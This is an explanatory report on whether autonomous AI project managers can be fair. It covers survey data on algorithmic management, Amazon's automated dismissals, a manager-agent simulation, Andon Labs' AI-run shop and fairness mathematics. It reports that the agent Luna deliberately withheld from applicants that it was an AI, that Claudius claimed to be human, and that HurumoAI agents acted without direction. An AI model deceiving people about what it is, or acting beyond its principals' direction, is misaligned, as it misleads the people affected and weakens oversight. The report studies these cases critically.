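# Autonomous AI project managers: whether they can be fair and what human oversight they need

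## What is an autonomous project manager?

An autonomous project manager is an AI system that plans a piece of work, assigns the parts to people, judges how those people did, and acts on its judgment without a person approving each step. So far, employers have mostly automated these tasks separately. One program draws up the rota, another times the work, another scores the staff, and a human manager usually still handles the output before it affects the worker. Using software to do all or part of a manager's work, with or without AI, is called algorithmic management. Employers can now try to combine these tasks in one system by using AI agents, which are programs built on language models that pursue a goal over many steps using tools such as email, calendars and databases.

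Suppose a hospital wants to move its appointment records to a new system by March and puts a project manager in charge of eight people. She first breaks the goal into tasks: copying the old records, testing the new screens, and training the reception staff. She assigns each task to someone, with a date. Then she tracks progress, finding out, for example, that the testing is late and why. She also has to judge the work, because copying the records isn't finished if the copies contain errors. Finally, she rewards or disciplines people, or passes her judgment to someone who can, since many project managers have no power to hire or fire.

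The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, drew up a list of 15 uses of managing software for a survey of employers. The list, in *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*, includes most of these steps. Four of the uses concern instruction: allocating schedules, allocating activities, matching clients to workers and giving task instructions. Seven concern monitoring, from whether a task is finished to a worker's location, fatigue and tone in calls and emails. The other four concern evaluation: setting targets, rewarding good performance, sanctioning poor performance and keeping a leaderboard. The list does not include breaking a goal into tasks. Conventional managing software generally manages people within a plan that already exists.

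### Degrees of delegation

At every step, software can advise a manager, decide subject to her approval, or decide alone. In the hospital project, these options might look like this.

| Function | Software advises | Software decides, a person approves | Software decides alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking down the goal | Suggests tasks and dates for the manager to rework | Produces a finished plan that binds the team once she signs it off | Issues the plan and revises it when a task slips |
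| Assigning tasks | Lists who is free and qualified | Fills the rota and holds it until she releases it | Sends people their tasks and shifts directly |
| Tracking progress | Shows her which tasks are late | Drafts a query to the late worker for her to send | Questions the worker and logs the answer |
| Judging work | Gathers examples for her to read | Proposes a rating for her to confirm | Enters the rating in the worker's file |
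| Rewarding and disciplining | Points out a pattern of missed dates | Prepares a bonus or a warning for her signature | Pays the bonus, issues the warning or cuts the shifts |

An autonomous manager is an AI system whose management decisions take effect without a person approving each one. A system still counts as autonomous if it has a human on the loop, meaning a person who watches it and can step in. With a human in the loop, a decision takes effect only after a person approves it. The two arrangements differ when the person does nothing. If a human manager goes on holiday for a week, a warning to a worker waits in her queue when she is in the loop, but reaches the worker when she is on the loop.

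Moving from advice to approval is also a bigger change than it seems. A manager who receives a list of late tasks still has to decide what to do about them, but one who receives a finished warning letter only has to sign it, and she may have to explain herself if she declines.

Autonomy is better judged for each decision than for the system as a whole. The same program may set the rota on its own but only recommend dismissals. Even when a person approves the final decision, the software's earlier decisions can influence it. If software gives one worker the most troublesome records all month and then counts her missed deadlines, the person who signs her warning is relying on a history that the software helped create.

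The stakes also matter. Routine task assignments, such as who tests the screens on Tuesday, don't need a hearing. The serious argument is about adverse decisions, which harm a worker through dismissal, discipline, demotion, or loss of pay or shifts. The boundary is not always clear, since a long run of poor assignments can cost someone a bonus even if no single decision looks adverse.

### Bias and fairness

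In the ordinary sense, a manager is biased if he leans for or against people for reasons that have nothing to do with their work: he likes them, they share his accent, they are women, they once complained about him. The lean need not be deliberate. Nor does it require a mind. A program that learns to rate staff from past ratings can pick up the old favouritism along with them, and a program that counts minutes away from the workstation will count against anyone whose health sends them to the bathroom more often. Plain error is a different defect. Software that misreads everybody's output at random is a bad manager, but it has no favourites. (Statisticians have turned the everyday notion into formal tests, but the everyday notion is enough to start with.)

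Fairness covers outcomes and procedures as well as the absence of bias. Fair outcomes depend on whether the people who did the work got the credit, and whether those who lost their jobs had really fallen short. Procedural fairness concerns how someone reaches a decision, including consistent rules, reasons, a hearing and an appeal. A boss may sack the right person without an explanation or a chance to reply, and a scrupulous hearing may still end in the wrong verdict. A fixed scoring rule offers consistency, because it works the same way every time. A hearing is harder to provide, because somebody has to be able to change the result after listening.

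### How much managing software already does

The main source for comparisons between countries is the OECD's employer survey. *Algorithmic Management in the Workplace* (Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu, 2025) presents it in full. Between June and August 2024, the polling company Ipsos telephoned 6,047 mid-level managers in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States, each answering for a firm with 20 or more employees. The researchers sampled by firm size and sector and weighted the answers to make them representative.

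The OECD counts a firm as a user if its manager reports at least one of the 15 uses. By that measure, Japan has the lowest adoption, at 40%, and the United States the highest, at 90%. The European countries are close together, with Italy at 76%, Germany and Spain both at 78%, and France at 81%. The OECD attributes the high totals to its broad definition, which includes software that collects data about workers without processing it. An electronic time clock could therefore be enough, and the software doesn't have to involve any AI.

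The countries differ more in how many uses firms report. More than three-quarters of the American managers reported ten or more of the 15, whereas European firms most often have between three and five, according to the OECD's *AI and work*. The countries differ even more in the kind of use. Stan (2026), in *The AI Act may not reach most workplace surveillance*, reports from the same survey that 67% of firms in the United States use software in punishing poor performance, compared with 4% across the four European countries and 1% in Japan. For rewarding good performance, the figures are 83% in the United States and 13% in Europe. American firms are also far more likely to track the speed of work (72% against 15%) and to monitor the content or tone of conversations, calls or emails (55% against 6%).

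These figures fit the OECD's summary, which gives a sanctioning rate of 14% across all countries. The unweighted average of the six countries is also 14%, (67 + 4 × 4 + 1) / 6 = 14, although no country's rate is close to that.

The OECD's definition covers both full and partial automation, so the 67% includes every firm that uses software in discipline, and we don't know how many let it act alone. A firm whose software lists the slowest workers for a manager to talk to may be counted with a firm whose software issues the warnings. The American answers are also strikingly uniform, with adoption around 90% for instruction, monitoring and evaluation alike, and very few firms reporting fewer than eight uses. This may be because US firms buy large software packages that include every function, whether or not anyone relies on it. Stan writes that the OECD attributes the gap to regulation. The OECD's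 policy brief is more guarded about the low take-up of the more intrusive and consequential tools, and mentions the attitudes of firms and workers and negotiation between them as well as regulation. A survey of this design cannot separate those causes.

On 14 October 2026 the European Commission published a newer survey, a Flash Eurobarometer of small and medium-sized enterprises and "mid-caps", the companies one size up. EUbusiness' *42 per cent of smaller European companies use AI* (2026) reports that 42% of these companies use AI or algorithmic management and another 21% plan to. The Commission's definition of algorithmic management includes both tools that automate decisions and tools that only make recommendations to a person.

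The 42% covers AI in general as well as algorithmic management, so it overstates how many of these firms manage staff by software. The most common use is customer service and client relations (47%), followed by performance monitoring (36%) and logistics, planning and staff scheduling (30%). EUbusiness gives the monitoring figure as a share of all the companies interviewed, but The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026) gives all three as shares of the companies that already use the tools. The Brussels Times must be right, because the share of all companies using the tools for customer service cannot exceed the 42% that use them at all. Roughly 15% of the surveyed companies therefore monitor performance with such tools, and about 13% use them for planning and scheduling.

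The OECD found monitoring tools in 67% of firms in its four European countries. The gap between 15% and 67% probably reflects differences in definition and sample more than any real change. The OECD asked about specific functions, counted simple data collection, and excluded firms with fewer than 20 employees. The Eurobarometer excluded the largest firms, and a manager who uses an electronic time clock may not think of it when asked about "algorithmic management".

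The Eurobarometer is more informative about how much companies delegate. EUbusiness reports that 90% of companies say people take the decisions, and that software alone accounts for only 2% of decisions. Most users describe their use as limited and experimental, and 49% of companies do not trust AI or automated systems with decisions about staff. These are employers' own accounts, and "people take the decisions" could describe a manager who weighs every case or one who approves whatever appears on the screen. Still, full autonomy looks rare among these firms.

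### The Baltimore warehouse

Even before AI agents, it could be hard to tell from outside who had made a decision. In 2018 a lawyer for Amazon wrote to the National Labor Relations Board, the US agency that hears complaints of unfair labour practices, about a worker who had objected to his dismissal. *Amazon letter shows company uses an automated system to monitor & terminate employees* (Lecher, 2019) made the letter public. Amazon had fired "hundreds" of people at one Baltimore warehouse between August 2017 and September 2018 for missing productivity quotas. The lawyer wrote that the company's system tracked each worker's rate and produced any warning or dismissal over quality or productivity "without input from supervisors".

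According to the letter, as reported in KUOW's *Amazon denies report that it fires workers by robot*, the system recorded "time off task" and triggered a warning when a worker missed the targets or left the workstation without explanation. Each day, managers asked about absences, including bathroom breaks, and could stop a warning if the answer satisfied them, so the warnings had a human on the loop. After several warnings, the lawyer wrote, the system ended the worker's employment automatically, with no human involved.

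Amazon disputed this with two slightly different claims. It told Lecher that supervisors could override the process, which describes a human on the loop for dismissals too. In the statement that KUOW quotes, it went further: "It is absolutely not true that employees are terminated through an automatic system." It said that the outside lawyer had made an error and that it was correcting the record with the board. Amazon did not dispute that the scale was considerable, and put productivity-related departures in Baltimore at about 300 over the period. SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026) gives the warehouse's full-time staff as about 2,500, which would make that roughly one job in eight.

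The letter's wording may partly reflect its purpose. An employer answering a complaint about a dismissal has a reason to show that it resulted from a uniform rule and not from a supervisor's grudge. When the press asks, the employer has a reason to emphasize the supervisors' role instead. Both accounts could describe the same software if supervisors had the power to override it but seldom did. SmarterArticles argues that the important question is whether anyone did intervene and on what basis, and Amazon gave no count of overrides in either reply.

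### Favourites and appeals

In *Amazon Fires Hundreds via Computer Algorithm. I'm Okay with That* (2019), the human resources writer Evil HR Lady, who otherwise wants people kept in charge of personnel matters, defended the Baltimore system, arguing that warehouse productivity is objective. Someone packing boxes either reaches the rate or does not, and a machine can record it as it happens. The hope for a manager without favourites has some merit, because a worker whom the supervisor dislikes has good reason to prefer being judged by a count.

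The hope depends on how much of the job can be measured by counting. In the hospital project, a manager could learn little from the number of records copied about the errors in them, or about who stayed late to help a colleague. Even in a warehouse, somebody has to choose the rate. Amazon told Lecher that it changes its rates only when more than 75% of a facility's workers are meeting their goals, so the standard for one person depends partly on how fast the others work. Managers who use such software disagree about whether it reduces bias in decisions. In the OECD survey, American managers commonly believed that it does, while managers in Europe and Japan were more likely to see no effect or a net increase in bias.

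People fear a manager whose decisions nobody can appeal. When the European Union polled the public in April and May 2024, 74% supported banning fully automated decisions at work, according to Eurobarometer's *Artificial Intelligence and the future of work* (2024). Managers have a similar worry. In the OECD survey, 28% of managers whose firms use the tools said it was unclear who would be accountable for a wrong decision, the most common complaint, and 27% said they could not follow the software's logic. The labour lawyers Aloisi and De Stefano (2026) add in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* that software can extend an employer's power well beyond what older forms of supervision could sustain. A foreman could not time every pause of every worker on a shift, which left workers some freedom.

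An autonomous project manager could be both less biased, as people mainly hope, and unfair in its procedures, as they mainly fear. A supervisor who has no say over a dismissal can't use it to act on a grudge, but he also can't stop a warning when he accepts that the worker was in the bathroom.

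## How well can an AI agent manage a project and its staff?

The Baltimore system did a narrow task, but software in charge of the hospital project would have to handle everything from planning to managing staff. Researchers have tested AI agents on such work in simulation, where they can run the same project several times and score the results. In April 2026, a company put an agent in charge of a real shop with paid staff.

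### The Manager Agent

In *Orchestrating Human-AI Teams*, Masters, Vellanki and colleagues (2025) at the London company DeepFlow propose a design for an "Autonomous Manager Agent", which they present as a research problem. A person, the "stakeholder", sets the goal and watches. The agent splits the goal into tasks, assigns them to a team of people and AI agents, tracks progress, changes the plan when something goes wrong and reports back. Masters and colleagues want to move the human from "in the loop" to "on the loop", because the system is meant to take over the work of coordination.

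The plan is a task graph. Each point in the graph is a task, and an arrow from one task to another means the second can't start until the first is done. In the hospital project, an arrow would run from copying the records to testing the screens, because the testers need records to look at. The manager redraws the graph whenever a task fails or the goal changes.

For the mathematics, Masters and colleagues use a partially observable stochastic game. This is a model of several decision-makers who share one situation, see only parts of it, and may want different things. "Stochastic" means that chance affects what happens: a worker with two days' work may need four. They write the situation at any moment as

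*s* = ⟨*G*, *W*, *C*, *X*, *U*⟩

Here *G* is the task graph, with the status and owner of each task. *W* is the list of workers, human and AI, with their skills, availability and cost. *C* holds the messages so far, and *X* holds everything the team has produced. *U* is the weights the stakeholder puts on aims such as speed, cost and quality.

At each step the manager picks an action. It can gather information by inspecting a task's log and output or reading the messages about it. It can change the task graph by adding or removing a task, splitting a large task into smaller ones, or making one task wait for another. It can also assign a task to a worker or send somebody a message. The workers act too, and the state of the project changes.

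The manager sees the graph, the workers' details and the messages. It may not see what is inside a finished document, how a worker did the job, or the stakeholder's weights, which can change during the project. Unless it inspects the copied hospital records, its only information about the copying is the status "finished".

The AI manager aims to maximize its expected total reward over the whole project. Part of the reward comes only at the end, for completing the project. The reward can also include time, cost and quality, weighted by the stakeholder's preferences. The manager may break soft constraints if it accepts the penalty, but hard constraints must always hold and carry large penalties.

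This reward includes the workers' interests only if somebody adds them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the hospital's director gives speed a weight of 0.6, quality 0.3 and economy 0.1. In one plan, the fastest typist does nothing but copy records for two months. That plan scores 0.9 for speed, 0.7 for quality and 0.8 for economy, so its total is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.83. In another plan, everybody takes a turn at the copying and learns the new system. It scores 0.7, 0.8 and 0.8, for a total of 0.74, so the manager rejects it. Neither total counts the typist's two months of copying. Suppose the director lowers speed to 0.5 and quality to 0.2, and gives a weight of 0.2 to sharing dull work evenly. If the first plan scores 0.1 on sharing and the second 0.9, the totals become 0.69 and 0.77, and the manager chooses the second plan.

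The workers in the model do have rewards of their own, such as finishing their tasks on time. Researchers can use these to represent a worker who puts their own tasks before the project, which the manager has to take into account. Masters and colleagues suggest that a good solution for the whole team would be a Pareto-optimal Nash equilibrium, where nobody can do better by changing only their own behaviour, and no alternative would make one party better off without making another worse off. This protects the typist very little, since sharing out the copying would slow the work somewhat and leave the stakeholder worse off.

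Masters and colleagues warn that an agent that learns from past data might keep giving career-building tasks to one group and tedious ones to another. They propose including formal tests of fair division in the agent's objective. A legal limit on working hours could be added as a hard constraint, but in both cases a person has to think of the requirement and add it.

### Twenty simulated projects

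Masters and colleagues built a simulator called MA-Gym to test current models and wrote 20 projects for it, including an airline launch, a marketing campaign, a contract negotiation and a university's accreditation. The staff are AI workers and simulated human workers, who can join or leave partway through. A simulated stakeholder answers questions and can change its preferences.

OpenAI's GPT-5 served as the manager under three sets of rules. Under the first, a low baseline for comparison, it could fill in only the details of randomly chosen actions. Under the second, it reasoned about the task graph at every step and chose its next action freely. Under the third, it read the plan once, assigned every task to the most suitable worker at the start, and did not intervene again. Each manager ran each project five times, with a limit of 100 actions per run.

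| How the agent managed | Goal completion | Constraint adherence |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 0.135 | 0.432 |
| Step by step | 0.313 | 0.589 |
| Everything assigned at the start | 0.502 | 0.475 |

The agent that assigned all the work in the first step and then stopped managing reached more of its goals than the one that kept managing step by step. Masters and colleagues conclude that a manager's interventions can do harm. Results varied widely, with standard deviations of about 0.2 for goal completion under both approaches. Assigning everything at once scored 0.373 higher on projects with a lot to get done, such as the marketing campaign. The step-by-step manager kept to the constraints better on projects consisting mostly of documents and audits (0.579 against 0.419).

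The step-by-step manager was also slow, taking an average of 46.9 simulated hours against 2.7 for random actions, largely because tasks given to humans delayed the tasks that followed. Assigning everything at the start shortened 16 of the 20 projects and cut nearly 83 hours from the marketing campaign. The step-by-step manager finished 80% of the tasks on its list but scored only 0.313 for reaching the goal. The agent can add tasks to the list, so it can complete many tasks without completing the project. The limit of 100 actions may also have hurt its performance, because inspecting and messaging count toward it.

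The constraint scores matter more to staff than the goal scores do. If worker protections go into the system as constraints, the manager that finishes more of the project is also more likely to break them. An employer who looked only at output and speed would choose that manager.

These 2025 results are a poor guide to the models of late 2026, because a change of model can greatly alter how an agent manages. In a comparison by Masters and colleagues, GPT-5 split tasks into smaller ones 14 times as often as the older GPT-4.1 and recorded 26 times as many dependencies between tasks. GPT-4.1 mostly sent messages and asked about progress. GPT-5 reached goal completion of 0.6 to 0.7 on analytics projects and product launches, although it still had bottlenecks, neglected the stakeholder and broke constraints. Even with newer models, the simulation cannot show how an agent handles a real person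 who keeps turning up late, because its human workers are programs.

### Luna's shop

Andon Labs, a startup in San Francisco, tests whether AI agents can run real ventures. It had already tried vending machines, radio stations and household robots, according to The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026). It then signed a three-year lease on a shop and handed it to an agent called Luna, which runs on Anthropic's language model Claude. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* reports that Luna received $100,000, a company card and internet access, with instructions to open the shop and make a profit. Luna chose the stock, set the prices and opening hours, and hired the staff. Andon Labs is the staff's legal employer and guarantees their pay. At the launch, the company wrote that "no one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone," but added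 "for now," according to Fortune (2026).

Luna advertised the jobs on Indeed and interviewed applicants by phone, offering some of them work after a single call of five to 15 minutes. It turned down computer science students who had applied out of curiosity because they had no retail experience, as many shop managers would have done. But it did not always tell applicants that it was an AI unless they asked. It explained that being AI-operated was "not something I'd lead with in a job listing" because it would confuse people and put off good candidates. daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*, a summary of Andon Labs' own account, gives the same motive, so the omission was deliberate. Applicants had an obvious interest in knowing that their boss would be an AI, but Luna put the shop's need for staff first.

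Some of Luna's management was incompetent. The day after the opening, it lost the staff rota and emailed every employee to ask whether anyone could come in. Accounting Today's *An AI agent takes over a store and orders too many candles* reports that Luna also decided on a whim not to staff a busy weekend as planned, then reversed itself after talking to the team. In June, two visitors from a hospital's digital psychiatry division tried to buy mugs. Customers had to order from Luna by telephone, but Luna was offline and the employee in the shop had no authority to take payment. The purchase took about two weeks of emails, and the mugs arrived broken.

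The AI agent Luna made most of these decisions without prior human approval. *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's name, gives orders for tinned seafood and changes to employees' schedules as examples. Luna referred problems to people when a tool broke or it was unsure of the strategy.

Luna was also a very lenient manager. Andon Labs runs a café in Stockholm under another agent, Mona, and its first report on the two agents found that they had approved all 26 requests for time off. LobsterBlog's *The Leniency Was the Leash* (2026) adds that seven of the requests came with less than 48 hours' notice and left the store closed. The agents also forgave 27 late arrivals without a warning, paid above the market rate, and raised their offers when people asked. Luna once offered to send an employee money through the payment app Venmo, although it had no account there.

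Lenient management did not always serve the worker. One employee asked to work every day in May to save for a car, and Luna agreed. LobsterBlog calls this a breach of California labour law. TechFeed, a Japanese site summarising a report by The Decoder, says only that it may have been one, because a seventh day in a row can entitle a worker to extra pay. Luna later commented, "I was optimizing for feeling like a good employer rather than being one." Andon Labs says it steps in when a decision is illegal or unethical, but if LobsterBlog is right, it missed a fairly simple case. The Stockholm café, however, passed an inspection by the Swedish labour authorities, according to Fortune.

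By August, about $61,200 of the $100,000 remained, and the shop had made no profit. Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers* reports that Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson blames the losses on Luna's leniency and poor business sense. The remaining balance probably makes the shop look worse than it was, because any new shop spends money on stock and fittings before it earns much.

The staff disagreed about what it was like to work there. Ynetnews quotes employees who found reporting to an algorithm "nauseating" and "disgusting". One employee told Pirate Wires (2026) that the job was the easiest he had ever had and called his manager "a damn near non-entity".

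### Late for 17 of 23 shifts

On 14 August 2026, Andon Labs announced that Luna had decided to dismiss one of the employees. TIME reported the decision the same day in *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One* (Perrigo, 2026).

Luna wrote an employee handbook before it hired staff. According to The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026), three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days would bring a formal written warning under the handbook, and repeated lateness could lead to dismissal. One employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts. On one of those shifts, when nobody else was on duty, the shop opened 68 minutes late. According to TechFeed, Luna logged only six of the 17 late arrivals and said nothing about the other 11.

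Andon Labs says the handbook had "disappeared" from Luna's memory. Agents of this kind are prone to such lapses because a language model works from the text that the surrounding software gives it. Older material has to be retrieved by searching stored notes, and a rule in those notes has no effect if nothing prompts the search.

*That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026) describes other complaints. Luna approved a snack run on the company card and then withdrew its approval, but the employee bought the snacks anyway. Another time, Luna told the employee to "STOP" because going out would have left the shop unattended.

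In the end, Andon Labs staff raised the matter themselves. They asked Luna to do "a deep memory search" for the guidelines and then consider whether this employee was "really the right fit". Luna found the handbook and proposed a warning, which TechFeed describes as spoken and Ynetnews and Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic* describe as formal. A staff member then pointed out that the employee had already received warnings. Luna reviewed the whole record, listed lateness, spending, ignored instructions and general unreliability, and recommended dismissal. It also offered the alternative of a final written warning with two weeks to improve, and advised that a person should deliver the news in conversation. Andon Labs staff reviewed the recommendation and dismissed the employee.

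LobsterBlog argues that Luna complied only once the human manager had made the desired outcome clear, and Barmann also thinks that people led it to the decision. The question about the "right fit" was not neutral. Andon Labs concedes that it had to remind Luna to act, but maintains that, to its knowledge, no AI boss had fired a human employee before. The decision had humans in the loop, who chose the moment, supplied the missing history and approved the result. The reviewers belonged to the company that had opened the case. If Amazon's lawyer described the Baltimore software correctly, it had dismissed people with far less human help eight years earlier. Luna's role was new because it had written the rule itself and weighed a mixed record of conduct, whereas the Baltimore system had counted minutes.

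The dismissal itself looks defensible, and Petersson says that a human manager would have acted much sooner. Whether the process was fair depends on the warnings, on which reports conflict. LobsterBlog says that Luna answered every late arrival with "no worries", while The Next Web says that Luna had spent months issuing progressive warnings and arranging extra training. The two accounts may describe different months, since the finding about 27 unpunished late arrivals comes from Andon Labs' first report on its AI managers and the dismissal from a later one. Without a written warning, an employee who has heard "no worries" a dozen times has some reason to think that the rule no longer applies.

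### The same case with other models

The reports also differ on which version of Claude was in charge. The Next Web names Claude Sonnet 4.6, while The Star and TechFeed name the later Claude Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 is more likely to have been in charge at the time of the dismissal, because The Star and TechFeed closely follow Andon Labs' own account of it. The company may have changed the model after the shop opened.

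The model version matters because recommendations varied when Andon Labs gave the same case to seven models, three times each. Four recommended dismissal every time, according to TechFeed. GPT-5.6 Terra, a recent OpenAI model, never did, and Andon Labs did not explain why. In general, the more capable models recommended dismissal more consistently. Andon Labs later tested the much older GPT-4o, which recommended dismissal in only 20% of runs.

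TechFeed notes that GPT-4o's reluctance to dismiss fits its reputation for agreeing too readily with users. The result is also weak evidence against the idea that Luna was only telling its questioner what they wanted to hear, because if so, a model prone to flattery should have recommended dismissal more often. Three runs per model are too few to settle this. Luna had also failed to notice the lateness and raise it unprompted, and TechFeed and The Star do not describe any model doing so in the replays.

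The same employee with the same record could therefore keep or lose the job depending on which model the employer chose. Human managers also differ in strictness, but a company that used one model in 200 shops would have equally strict managers in all of them, and an update could make them all stricter overnight, even if the handbook stayed the same.

Hiring a replacement went worse. The candidate had changed jobs often and had missed the first interview. In all 21 replays, the models recommended hiring them anyway, treating the many jobs as broad experience. When Andon Labs reminded the models of the trouble with the previous employee, they switched to checking references first in 18 of the 21 replays. Luna could not reach any referees. It gave the candidate a paid trial shift and then recommended hiring again, as the models also did in 17 of the 21 replays. Andon Labs finally required one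 successful reference check, and the candidate did not get the job. The stronger models had no evident advantage in this hiring decision.

### Which failures would a better model fix?

A lost rota is a failure of capability. It harms staff at random, and it should become rarer as models and the software around them improve. Andon Labs' earlier work with Anthropic gives some reason to expect this. In Project Vend, an agent called Claudius ran a small shop in Anthropic's lunchroom. It lost money, claimed to be a human in a blue blazer, and let staff talk it into selling tungsten cubes at a loss. In the second phase, Claudius had a newer model and better tools for tracking customers, stock and payments. The Next Web reports that loss-making weeks largely disappeared. Because the model and the tools changed together, we cannot say how much each contributed. Anthropic still found the agent worryingly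 naive about contracts, security threats and impostors.

Luna's passivity may also be partly due to set-up. A co-founder of HurumoAI, a startup that makes an AI agent application, staffed the company entirely with AI agents and let them talk freely among themselves. In Briefly's *All of My Employees Are AI Agents, and So Are My Executives*, the co-founder describes getting an unexpected call from the chief technology officer, an agent named Ash. The agents had been talking and deciding to do things without anyone's direction. An employer who set up an agent not to wait for instructions might get this behavior instead, and with human staff, the unrequested decisions would affect people.

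Better memory would also have stopped Luna from forgetting its rule, but the forgetting raises a question of fairness too. Luna applied the handbook to one person, after its employer had asked about them. The 27 late arrivals it had forgiven came from two shops and presumably involved other people, and there is no report that anyone asked for a search of their records. Enforcing a rule only when a superior names someone allows the favouritism that software is supposed to remove, while the employee sees only an impartial machine consulting the handbook. A perfect memory would not prevent this if the agent still waited for someone to be named. Nor would it tell the agent whether lateness it had excused in May should count against an employee in July.

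Pay raises a similar problem. In April, SFist's *AI Store Manager Paying Female Employees Less, Can't Stop Ordering Candles* (2026) cited a New York Times observation that the two women Luna had hired were earning less. The gap may have an innocent explanation, such as experience, and with so few employees it cannot establish a pattern. But the agents raise an offer whenever somebody asks, which would be enough to produce one. Without any malfunction, two equally good workers can end up on different pay because one of them was shy or thought the first offer was final.

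Claw Times, citing NBC News, reports that Luna saw a single still image of an employee using a phone during a slow hour and tightened the handbook's phone rules for everyone. Petersson said that it felt "dystopian". Luna had read the image correctly but had no reason to ask the employee about it first. A more capable model with a better camera would produce more such rules unless somebody told it to ask.

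Andon Labs also measured whether models side with staff or the business when their interests conflict. According to LobsterBlog, the Chinese model GLM 5.2 sided with the employees in 63% of such cases, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sided with the business in 74%. Reasonable people would also disagree about many of these cases, so neither figure is an error rate. Petersson expects the balance to shift because developers are increasingly training models "to be more ruthless and follow goals". An agent that pursued profit more capably would have kept the shop open and dismissed the latecomer sooner. It would treat the staff better only if their interests were part of its goal, and the agent at Andon Market was told to make a profit.

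## What would make a manager unbiased?

An employer who wants to make fair treatment part of an agent's goal must first define it. Researchers have tried to define it since the 1960s, when they asked whether educational and employment tests treated different groups alike. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) recounts how they soon found that several sensible definitions could not all hold at once.

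### Three tests of a promotion round

Suppose a manager, human or artificial, chooses whom to promote from two groups of workers, A and B. Let *D* = 1 stand for a worker the manager promotes, and *Y* = 1 for a worker who would succeed in the higher job. A group fairness measure compares how decisions or errors fall on the two groups. (The upright bar in the formulas means "among".)

Under equal selection rates, also known as statistical parity, the manager promotes the same share of each group:

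P(*D* = 1 | A) = P(*D* = 1 | B)

The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the law against workplace discrimination, has a looser version called the four-fifths rule. According to *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026), a selection rate below 80% of the most favoured group's rate counts as evidence of adverse impact under this rule.

Under equal error rates, a worker who would succeed has the same chance of promotion in either group, and so does a worker who would fail:

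P(*D* = 1 | *Y* = 1, A) = P(*D* = 1 | *Y* = 1, B)

P(*D* = 1 | *Y* = 0, A) = P(*D* = 1 | *Y* = 0, B)

The top line compares true positive rates and the bottom line false positive rates.

Under equal precision, a promotion is equally good evidence of ability in both groups, because the same share of the promoted workers succeed:

P(*Y* = 1 | *D* = 1, A) = P(*Y* = 1 | *D* = 1, B)

Suppose each group has 100 people, and 60 in group A and 30 in group B would succeed in the higher job. In both groups, the manager promotes 80% of the people who would succeed and mistakenly promotes 20% of those who would not.

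| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would succeed | 60 | 30 |
| Promoted, and succeed | 48 | 24 |
| Promoted, and fail | 8 | 14 |
| All promoted | 56 | 38 |
| Precision | 86% | 63% |

The error rates are equal, but group B's selection rate is only 68% of group A's, so the manager fails the four-fifths rule. A promoted worker from group B is also far more likely to fail in the new job than one from group A.

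### Why the tests conflict

This manager has no prejudice at all. The same 20% mistake simply has more people to act on in group B, where 70 would fail, than in group A, where 40 would. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, put the relationship into one equation:

FPR = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × TPR

FPR and TPR are the false and true positive rates, PPV is the precision, and *p* is the base rate, meaning the share of the group who would succeed. If *p* differs between two groups while PPV and TPR are the same, FPR has to differ. Suppose the manager must keep 86% precision in group B too, and still find 24 of its 30 good candidates. It can then wrongly select only four of the other 70 people, a false positive rate of about 6%, compared with 20% for group A. In practice, a manager with no better information would have to set a higher threshold for group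 B, and would pass over more of its good candidates as well.

Equal selection rates are no easier to combine with equal error rates. A group's selection rate is *p* × TPR + (1 − *p*) × FPR, where *p* is its base rate. When the error rates match, the gap between the groups' selection rates is the difference in base rates times the difference between TPR and FPR. Here that is 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18, which is the 18-person gap between 56 and 38. The gap closes only if the base rates are equal or if TPR equals FPR, which would make the manager's selections no better than random. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) likewise finds that the two measures are compatible only under an extra precondition.

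Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for managers who score people instead of answering yes or no. Their first condition is calibration, which means that within each group, for example, 70% of the workers who score 0.7 should succeed. Their second is balance, which means that the people who would succeed should have the same average score in both groups, and so should the people who would fail.

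The proof takes a few lines, here in a version close to Smola and Smola's. Call the average score of those who would succeed *y*, and that of the others *x*. Calibration makes each group's average score equal to its base rate, so in the promotion example

0.60 = 0.60*y* + 0.40*x*

0.30 = 0.30*y* + 0.70*x*

Subtracting one line from the other gives 0.30 = 0.30(*y* − *x*), so *y* − *x* = 1. Scores run from 0 to 1, so *y* must be 1 and *x* must be 0. This means everyone who would succeed scores 1, everyone else scores 0, and the manager never makes a mistake. If the base rates were equal, the two lines would be identical and an imperfect score could satisfy both. All the conditions can therefore hold only when prediction is perfect or base rates are equal, and Kleinberg and colleagues show that they can nearly hold only when prediction is nearly perfect or base rates are nearly equal.

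No one can perfectly predict how a person will do in a job they have never held. Even perfect prediction would not equalize selection rates, since a perfect manager would promote 60 people from group A and 30 from group B. The exception for equal base rates is more hopeful, because an employer who finds that two groups would succeed about equally often has no mathematical excuse for failing any of the tests badly.

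The best-known dispute over these measures concerned COMPAS, a program that US courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. The news organization ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been labeled high-risk. The developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk label was equally accurate for both groups. Chouldechova showed that the two findings were compatible. Because 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants in the data had reoffended, a label that was equally accurate for both groups was bound to have unequal error rates.

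### Which inequality should a manager accept?

Each choice in the promotion example harms different people. With equal error rates, a good candidate from either group has an 80% chance of promotion. But 37% of the people promoted from group B then fail, against 14% from group A, and colleagues who notice have a reason to doubt everyone newly promoted from group B, including the 24 who are good at the job. Kleinberg and colleagues similarly point out that uncalibrated scores give their users an incentive to treat people with the same score differently. Equal precision removes that incentive, but some good candidates in group B then miss out on promotion.

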